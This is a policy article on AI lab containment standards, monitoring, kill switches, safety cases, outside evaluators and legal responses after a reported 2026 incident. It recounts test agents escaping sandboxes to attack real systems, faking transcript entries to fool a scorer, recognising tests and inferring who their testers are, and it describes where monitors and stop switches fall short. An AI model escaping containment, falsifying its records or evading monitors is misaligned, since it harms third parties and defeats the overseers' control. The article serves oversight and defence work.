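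Better models can also improve monitoring. OpenAI found that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors running on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, although it had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. A strong model is therefore a reasonable choice of monitor, but it may share blind spots with a closely related model under test. A lab would do better to combine it with other kinds of evidence, such as network records, as OpenAI does for sensitive work.

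OpenAI has one way to estimate how much part of its monitoring system misses. For some work, a first check sends suspicious activity to a more thorough reviewer, along with a random 5 per cent of the activity it didn't flag. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the first check had missed about 60. The estimate would leave out problems the reviewer also missed, and it isn't available for frontier training, which doesn't use the first check.

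An unannounced drill would be a better test of the whole system. A lab could put an agent with instructions to escape inside a copy of its environment, connected to a simulated internet. On-call staff wouldn't know that the alert was part of a drill, and the lab would measure the time from the escape to the agent's last action. It could repeat the drill at night and on weekends, sometimes with the automatic stop disabled to see whether staff stopped the agent in time.

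Models in such drills may recognise that the setting is artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise. Drills would then reveal less about how often a model tries to escape on its own. This matters much less for timing the response, because the lab has told the agent to escape and is measuring how long its own staff and shutdown systems take to respond.

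## What containment standards require in practice

Before July 2026, OpenAI's published rules covered releasing a model more than where the company could test it. They allowed OpenAI to run a safeguards-off hacking test on a model below the Critical level without first showing that its sandbox worked. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI have all added rules about the test environment itself, though some are only recommendations or goals.

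### The rules before the July breach

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical capability level. For models at the High level, OpenAI could wait until release or large-scale internal use, and a hacking test doesn't obviously count as either.

The written evidence also arrived late. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that Safeguards Reports would describe a model's protections and how well they worked. The Safety Advisory Group would read these reports before recommending whether the model was safe enough to deploy, by which time the riskiest tests would usually be over.

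A lab also learns that a model is Critical largely by testing it, so the first dangerous test can happen before the strict rules take effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's 2025 revision of the framework kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, was written partly to comply with Californian and European law. Its risk assessments apply to externally deployed models, and to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get round oversight. Two months later, a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release led the attack on Hugging Face.

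Other labs' policies had a similar weakness. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, labs said they would halt development if a dangerous capability emerged before they had protections ready. That commitment takes effect only after somebody has discovered the capability. Labs also said their tests wouldn't underestimate what a model could do, which pushes them towards testing with safeguards off.

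Anthropic made a promise of the first kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, then dropped it in February 2026. The policy's 2025 version also called for something like a safety case for sufficiently advanced models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, quotes the commitment to an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. But an argument about a model's goals wouldn't necessarily have led anyone to check whether a test machine was offline.

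AISI had published the most practical guidance on containment. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, came with a protocol that divides isolation into three parts:

- Tooling: which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code at all.
- Host: what stops the model from breaking out of its sandbox and into the machine that runs it.
- Network: which other systems, including the internet, the model can reach.

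Testers choose a level for each part. A model that only answers questions about hacking might not need to run code, which makes the other two parts much less important. A model that writes exploits does need to run code, so testers would need a strong host barrier and a closed network. The toolkit offers ordinary containers for simpler tests and separate virtual machines for high-risk ones. The test software runs outside the sandbox and sends in the model's commands, so the model doesn't control it. Senior staff and technical leads decide case by case how much isolation to use.

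METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) adopted parts of the toolkit. Its method seems sound, but it works only if staff judge the risk correctly. In July 2026 AISI left the network open because its staff had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models. When AISI released the toolkit, it mainly worried that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes on purpose.

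An agent can also learn about its testers without leaving the sandbox. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken precautions against this. Testers therefore need to check what information is inside the sandbox as well as what the agent can reach from it.

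### OpenAI's new rules

In its August post, OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. The rule also covers software that an agent could compromise through its output. One example might be an automated scorer that opens an agent's files, since a malicious file could attack it.

OpenAI applies its strictest controls to Astra, its cyber models, and all other cyber-related work. Covering all cyber work partly solves the problem of choosing containment before measuring a model's ability, because every new model gets the strictest environment for its first hacking test. The monitoring rule depends more on guessing correctly, because OpenAI has to estimate whether a new model matches GPT-5.6 Sol to decide whether the rule applies.

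For credentials, OpenAI says it has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time instead of only when a job needs them. These changes respond directly to what happened in July, when thousands of agents shared one login. A reduction is harder to judge than a ban, because OpenAI could cut standing privileges substantially and still leave one that an agent could exploit.

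OpenAI's late-September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, are more detailed but less binding. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI presented them as its current best practices and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't directly cover a separate hacking evaluation, though many of the same methods would work there.

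For the tasks, OpenAI suggests that people and agents review the training data, and that developers adjust the scoring to penalise models that try to exploit their environment. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and decide in advance what rate would block a run. They should not give automated graders a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide misconduct.

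OpenAI recommends testing containment by using checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandbox and everything around it. Recent checkpoints narrow the gap in ability between the attacking models and the stronger model in training, but the lab needs a safe place to run them, so OpenAI asks for a safety analysis before they are run. It also wants developers to attack every service the model could reach, including the stored copy of the internet.

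Another recommendation is to keep transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them later. This would make investigations much more reliable, but it would also preserve faked entries like those from July. To detect them, a lab also needs a separate record of what the machine actually did, made by a system the agent can't access.

Mowshowitz doubts that better infrastructure will be enough, but he welcomed the guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he wrote that the guidelines would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented them, though he didn't know whether that would be enough.

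### A central switch

In November OpenAI turned one of its goals into a requirement. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, as Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports. OpenAI enforces this with a system called Control Room, announced on 9 November, which works as follows:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code gets a unique number from Control Room.
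2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because research code is decentralised and changes constantly. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the new system, introduced after an automatic stop failed in September, works even if the job ignores a shutdown instruction. If Control Room breaks down, the engine refuses every request. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, that protection already covered frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other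 work within days. The company also checks for models running outside the system.

A model should stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The delay exists because the engine stores permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. But it could take much longer for someone to give the order. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to order a stop. If both steps took the full time, the model could keep working for just over an hour, about as long as Claude Mythos 5's malicious package stayed on PyPI. An automatic order would be much faster, and The Insider reports that OpenAI's monitors can issue one.

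Stopping the model also may not stop what it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says the underlying research process may keep running without further output from the model. If an agent had already launched a program to copy files to another server, the program could presumably continue until somebody shut down the machine or cut its connection. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, or figures for how often it has used the system and how many false alarms have stopped a job.

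It is also unclear how much an approved safety case proves. In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and six weeks later it required one for every agentic job. These are consistent if the company now demands a written argument each time but can't yet make it as rigorous as it would like. The September escape happened under a safety case whose main assumptions were wrong.

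The scheme OpenAI set out on 18 November arranges these controls by stage. During training and testing, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it doesn't yet know whether the model will behave. Sandboxes limit what the model can do, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to get out or to contact agents they should be isolated from. A model needs a safety review before it does practical work inside the company, where it gets more access and OpenAI relies more on its alignment.

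### Anthropic, AISI and the search for a common standard

Anthropic's August rules are simpler than OpenAI's scheme. They keep cyber evaluations offline by default and require testers to verify the connection before each one. They cover far fewer kinds of failure, but they are easier to check and address the mistake behind Anthropic's own cases. A lab with excellent monitoring and a 35-second switch would still need to verify the connection before each evaluation.

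After its July incident, AISI committed to tightening control of internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessing how it designs evaluations and their environments. On 1 October it reported that it had made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work.

The commitment on test design deserves more attention because impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to the trouble at both OpenAI and AISI. A sandbox can contain an agent that looks for another way to finish a task, but a better-designed task might give it less reason to do so.

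On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, in which it argued that risks now appear earlier, during development, and that several existing practices haven't kept up. AISI wants to work with companies on practices that could later become formal technical standards, but it isn't trying to make them mandatory.

In the United States, CAISI has agreed to evaluate models that companies submit voluntarily, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that it remained unclear what testing standards the agency would use. Those standards could define how well a model must behave before release or how securely a tester must handle it, which are separate requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

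On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI also suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations to compare models from different labs.

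Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *pᵢ* each time, over *N* tokens, then

perplexity = (1/*p₁* × 1/*p₂* × … × 1/*p_N*)^(1/*N*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

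A lab can calculate a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, without giving the model any tools or letting it attack anything. Perplexity is therefore attractive as an early warning, because the lab could decide on containment before running the first hacking test. But two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in hacking ability if one has had much more reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools. Perplexity might help a lab decide when to tighten containment, but it would be a poor reason to loosen it.

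### What the rules cover

The table separates rules and controls already in use from goals and partial measures. There is no common standard, so each organisation has to answer the questions in the last column itself.

| Subject | In force | Goals and partial measures | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | OpenAI: no live internet in frontier training. Anthropic: evaluations offline by default, with a check before each cyber evaluation. AISI: tighter controls on internet access | OpenAI: most evaluation offline too | When a test is important enough to go online |
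| Isolation | OpenAI: sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter | AISI: staff match isolation to the risk of each test | How much isolation a given level of hacking ability calls for |
| Credentials | No general ban at OpenAI | OpenAI: fewer standing privileges and shared services | Which passwords and keys a test environment may contain |
| Monitoring | OpenAI: training and evaluation with tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI: real-time monitoring | OpenAI: an alert within 30 minutes | What share of escape attempts the monitor must catch |
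| Power to stop a run | OpenAI: staff pause a run unless they can dismiss a critical alert in 30 minutes; Control Room then blocks output within 35 seconds | OpenAI: an automatic pause before harm occurs | How to stop programs that the agent has already launched |
| Tamper-proof records | No binding rule in OpenAI's guidelines | OpenAI: write-once transcripts | Who or what keeps a separate record of the agent's actions |
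| Adversarial testing | OpenAI: continuous attacks on its own environment | OpenAI: attacks by checkpoints from the current training run | How many failed attacks are enough |
| Review of test design | OpenAI: an approved safety case for each agentic research job. AISI: a reassessment of its evaluations and environments | OpenAI: people and agents review training tasks | What evidence a safety case must contain |
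| Notice to affected outsiders | No industry-wide rule | OpenAI: public reports on selected incidents. UK government: procedures for responding to incidents | How soon a lab must tell the people affected |

Notice to outsiders is the least developed part of containment standards. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting unexpected behaviour by its models. Employees can flag a case, and safety staff investigate it and decide whether to make it public. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that complex cases involving third parties, such as the Hugging Face breach, would go through a "Large Investigation" track.

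Public disclosure and notice to a victim serve different purposes. A company that has been hacked needs to know immediately which passwords to change, even if a public report takes weeks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no explicit standard for disclosure and said it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised procedures for containing such incidents and supporting the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

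### One evaluation, from approval to shutdown

Suppose a lab has trained a model that it expects to be better at hacking than any it has tested. The lab wants to run the model 200 times, with safeguards off, on a new cyber range that imitates a small hospital. It has adopted the strongest of the measures above, including those that are still only recommendations.

The team starts with a safety case, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. The paper defines a safety case as an argument that applies to a given context, so a safety case for 200 separate runs on this range doesn't cover 2,000 runs, or 200 agents that can talk to each other.

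In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks offensive cyber capability. The team can't use that argument for a model this strong. It makes two claims instead:

1. An agent can't reach anything outside the range.
2. If an agent does get out, staff will stop it before it causes harm.

Suppose the team estimates that the first claim fails in one run out of 1,000, and that the second then fails one time in 10. The chance of harm in any one run is

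1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Over 200 independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful incident is about 2 per cent. Reviewers can discuss whether that is low enough, which is more useful than discussing whether the sandbox is "secure". They should also ask where the numbers came from. To support the first number with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need to see a comparable model fail in about 3,000 escape attempts without a single success.

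The reviewers then check the test itself. Someone on the team has to complete the hospital task using only the tools the agent will have, to show that it is possible. The team also searches for real organisations with the same name as the fictional hospital and changes the name if it finds one. The instructions list the systems the agent may attack and put everything else off limits. These steps don't require advanced security work, and they address several of the mistakes that led agents to real targets in 2026.

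The team next picks the strictest setting for host and network isolation and lists every connection that remains. A list isn't enough, because people at Irregular and Anthropic mistakenly believed their machines were offline. On the morning of the test, staff therefore try to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox and keep the results. In this example, one attempt succeeds through a service that collects performance statistics. The reviewers refuse approval until the team has removed the connection and repeated the whole check.

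Staff also search the sandbox for passwords, keys and files that reveal who runs it. Each run gets its own temporary login, which works only on the range and expires when the run ends. If two runs can use the same login to leave files for each other, the reviewers should reject the calculation above, because it assumes the runs are independent.

To support the second claim, the team runs an unannounced drill in which a scripted agent tries to contact a dummy server. The reviewers want the times of the first contact, the alert, the order to stop and the model's last output, and the time when the last program the agent launched stopped running. If the model stopped after two minutes but one of its programs kept sending data for another 40, the stop took 42 minutes.

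After approval, the team begins with five runs and watches all of them. It moves on to 50, and then to the rest, only if there have been no attempts to leave the range and the monitors have recorded every run properly. The lab writes these conditions into the safety case beforehand, so the team doesn't have to decide under deadline pressure whether an odd result matters.

At 2:10 a.m., during the 61st run, a monitor detects the agent probing an address outside the test range and automatically triggers a stop. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds, and a second control shuts down the virtual machine so that programs running on it can't continue. The other active runs stop too, because they might share the same weakness.

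Staff then compare the agent's transcript with network records kept by a separate system. If the records show that every attempt failed, the team can repair the fault and submit a revised safety case. If the agent reached somebody's server, the lab tells the owner what the agent accessed and when, without waiting to find out why it happened. The lab also checks the earlier 60 runs for the same behaviour, since earlier attempts may not have triggered an alert.

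Even when a test is uneventful, the lab needs evidence that it was shut down properly. The lab confirms that the temporary logins no longer work, removes the machines and keeps the records where nobody can alter them. It also looks for anything an agent may have left behind, such as a new account or a scheduled program.

### The cost of complying

The best public figure is still OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20 per cent for monitoring. It varies considerably with the type of work and applies only to the computing that runs the monitored models.

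Monitoring is cheap for a single evaluation. If each of the 200 runs cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, running the model would cost $33,600 and monitoring it about $6,700. At the same rate, monitoring would cost about $20 million in a training run that spent $100 million on running the model.

Proving that the sandbox works can cost far more than monitoring it. At the same price per attempt, the 3,000 escape attempts would cost $504,000, 15 times the cost of the evaluation they are meant to protect. The lab could spread that cost over many tests if the environment stayed the same, but a stronger model or a substantial change to the environment would require new attempts. This makes physical isolation more attractive, because staff can check it without paying for thousands of attacks.

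The time lost is harder to calculate. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said people cannot proceed with a job until it meets the August requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. AISI took about two months to restart most of its evaluations after stopping its July runs. OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews.

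Much of that delay came from rebuilding environments that were already in use. A lab that designs its next environment to meet the rules from the start should lose less time, though it will still have to write and review a safety case for each new kind of job. A central switch can also cause delays. OpenAI's engine refuses all requests when Control Room fails, so a fault in that one safety system can halt every research job that depends on it. Refusing requests is the right default for dangerous work, but it gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep Control Room reliable and tempts it to make exceptions if the system isn't.

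Small evaluators can avoid some of these costs by using AISI's free toolkit, but they still have to supply the staff. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. Many small testing groups would struggle to spare that many people. They could run their most dangerous tests only during working hours and shut the machines down every evening, but a 15-hour test wouldn't fit into one working day.

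## Who should decide when testing starts or resumes

At present, someone who works for the lab reads the safety case and decides whether a test can start, or restart after a failure. A common containment standard would reduce disagreement, but people would still have to judge whether a particular environment met it. Supporters of outside approval think a company under commercial pressure shouldn't make that judgement alone, while opponents doubt that anyone else can make it well.

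### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review of the July breach, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board, saw "a meaningful risk" that people could very soon lose control of AI for good, with catastrophic results, and thought OpenAI wasn't on track to make that risk acceptably small.

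But a board is badly placed to supervise individual tests, because directors can't overrule a decision that nobody has reported. In June, on-call staff decided to let the suspicious run continue.

In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Different people should probably hold the powers to stop and restart a run, because a mistaken restart can harm outsiders, while a mistaken stop wastes some computing time. A lab could let any responder stop a run, but require a senior person outside the team whose work is on hold to approve the restart.

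Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on safeguards. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can appoint a majority of its directors. This gives the trustees serious power over who runs Anthropic, but it works too slowly to be of much use when a hacking test is about to start.

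Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. The standard is demanding, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it. Zinner notes that even Jensen Huang, who would leave the decision to the labs, welcomes outside auditors. The open question for Zinner is whether auditors see the evidence before the lab decides.

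### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has given outsiders the most access so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

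Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review.

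Altman promised "employee-like access" too, in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November cover four organisations with narrower jobs:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
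- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits matter because employees often know where the problems are. In May, for instance, a team inside OpenAI had already seen the message board that the company's incident leaders later missed.

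OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Judging by the announced scopes, none will inspect a sandbox before a hacking test either. METR's main assignment covers a training run, but the July attack came from an evaluation.

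OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is a useful protection. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one of these.

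These terms still improve on earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. For the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer, METR and Redwood Research wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organizations couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

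A staff dispute at OpenAI has made outside access harder to trust. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers who had all worked closely on the METR investigation of the July breach, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators.

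No lab has announced that its evaluators can veto a test. An evaluator with good access and the right to publish can embarrass a company into waiting, but only if the evaluator learns about the test beforehand and can speak out in time.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The voluntary White House accord of September commits its signatories to using independent outside auditors. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that President Trump, when asked whether the accord was binding, said it was "morally" binding. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of fulfilling the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

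A company that chooses its own auditor may choose one that depends on it. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts somewhat in its favour.

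Funding an evaluator through donations avoids the most direct conflict of interest. METR raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. That is a lot for a nonprofit but very little compared with the budgets of the companies it examines, and METR still needs those companies to give it access.

### What the laws reach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American state law that bears most directly on internal testing. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from using models inside the company. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of that internal risk, but they don't need state approval to run a test.

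SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but an escape from a sandbox doesn't automatically count as one. The main categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

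The July breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in known damage. But agents faked entries in their records, so California could argue that the last category applied. OpenAI could answer that the fakes were small tests aimed at an automated scorer. A duty to report containment failures shouldn't depend on who wins that argument. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but that doesn't help if the incident falls outside the definition.

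Some newer state measures would add outside checks. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits. In September, OpenAI endorsed two California bills that were then awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. SB 813 would require independent risk assessments, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors (Nair, 2026, *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*). Such audits could reveal that a lab had ignored warnings or failed to check its network, but unless a law ties them to particular tests, they will usually take place after the test is over.

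The EU has stronger powers over a narrower set of models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The prototype that led the July attack never went on the market, so the Commission would have had a much easier case for acting on GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that took part, than on the prototype.

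The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, covers more of a model's life. It asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. It also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, doesn't define "appropriate". They propose a shared vocabulary for types and levels of access, which would at least make it clear when two labs that promise "deep access" mean different things.

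OpenAI has asked for federal rules covering all the leading developers. In June it proposed mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but argued that regulators shouldn't decide whether a company could deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the proposal OpenAI published in September included independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before deployment. A gate before deployment comes too late to govern a hacking test. Nair also criticises the plan for favouring established companies, although it would exempt startups and open-weight models.

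High-containment biology has stricter rules. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before it can hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Inspectors visit the site, and the laboratory must report any release immediately and get separate approval before certain experiments. Under similar rules for AI, a regulator would license a test site for models up to a certain hacking ability and require a new approval for a stronger model or a major change to the network.

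That is the only arrangement here designed to let an outsider say no before anything has gone wrong:

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | When | Power to refuse a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk teams see | During the work | None announced |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Models, records and staff within an agreed scope | During pilots lasting weeks or months | None announced |
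| California's SB 53 | The company's framework, summaries of internal risk and reports of qualifying incidents | After the company has made its assessment or an incident has happened | None |
| European Commission | Documents and, if it chooses, the model | Mainly once the model is on the market | It can restrict a model on the market, but has no general say over earlier tests |
| Courts | Evidence that each side obtains | Usually after harm | A judge can order a company to stop |
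| Licensing on the biosafety model | The site, its staff and the planned work | Before work starts | Yes |

Researchers constantly change training environments, so a licence for one would soon be out of date. Licensing therefore suits a fixed evaluation site much better than a large training run.

### How authorities have responded

The strongest demand for containment before further testing came from fifteen state attorneys general. They told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could demonstrate that it could test safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also told it to preserve documents and protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. A letter can't compel a company to do any of this, and the Pennsylvania announcement doesn't name anyone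 to judge whether OpenAI has shown it can test safely. The announcement also wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama followed with a subpoena in August. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. His motion is part of a lawsuit that began in June over ChatGPT's effects on users. The motion quoted OpenAI's calls for regulation, which Uthmeier treated as a request for help. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had asked governments to "tie them to the mast."

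Florida's request comes closest to requiring outside approval, but it is far too broad for this purpose because it covers harmless models as well as those with exceptional hacking skill. Tom's Hardware doubts that a Florida court could control development elsewhere, since the law cited in the motion provides for statewide injunctions. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October, three days after the filing.

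California's case fits the July breach better. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, which in California law means a harm to a considerable number of people. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given that OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The suit would force OpenAI to secure its test environments and monitor its models, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

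The complaint alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) points out that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

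The fines alone wouldn't worry OpenAI much. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is a tenth of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the July breach. The state could claim far more violations, for example by counting the people it says OpenAI misled about safety. But its more important requests are for a court order on testing and for any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. To write such an order, a judge would have to define a secure test environment without an agreed standard to rely on.

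The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July breach and is also expected to examine METR. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Consumer law works best against a company that promised one thing and did another, so it could more easily punish a lab that exaggerated its containment than one that promised nothing.

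Other governments may also have victims to protect. Florida's motion and California's complaint both cite unauthorised access by OpenAI's models to Australian government systems. The White House has shown little interest in compulsory approval. CNBC reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let it continue.

### Who pays the people affected

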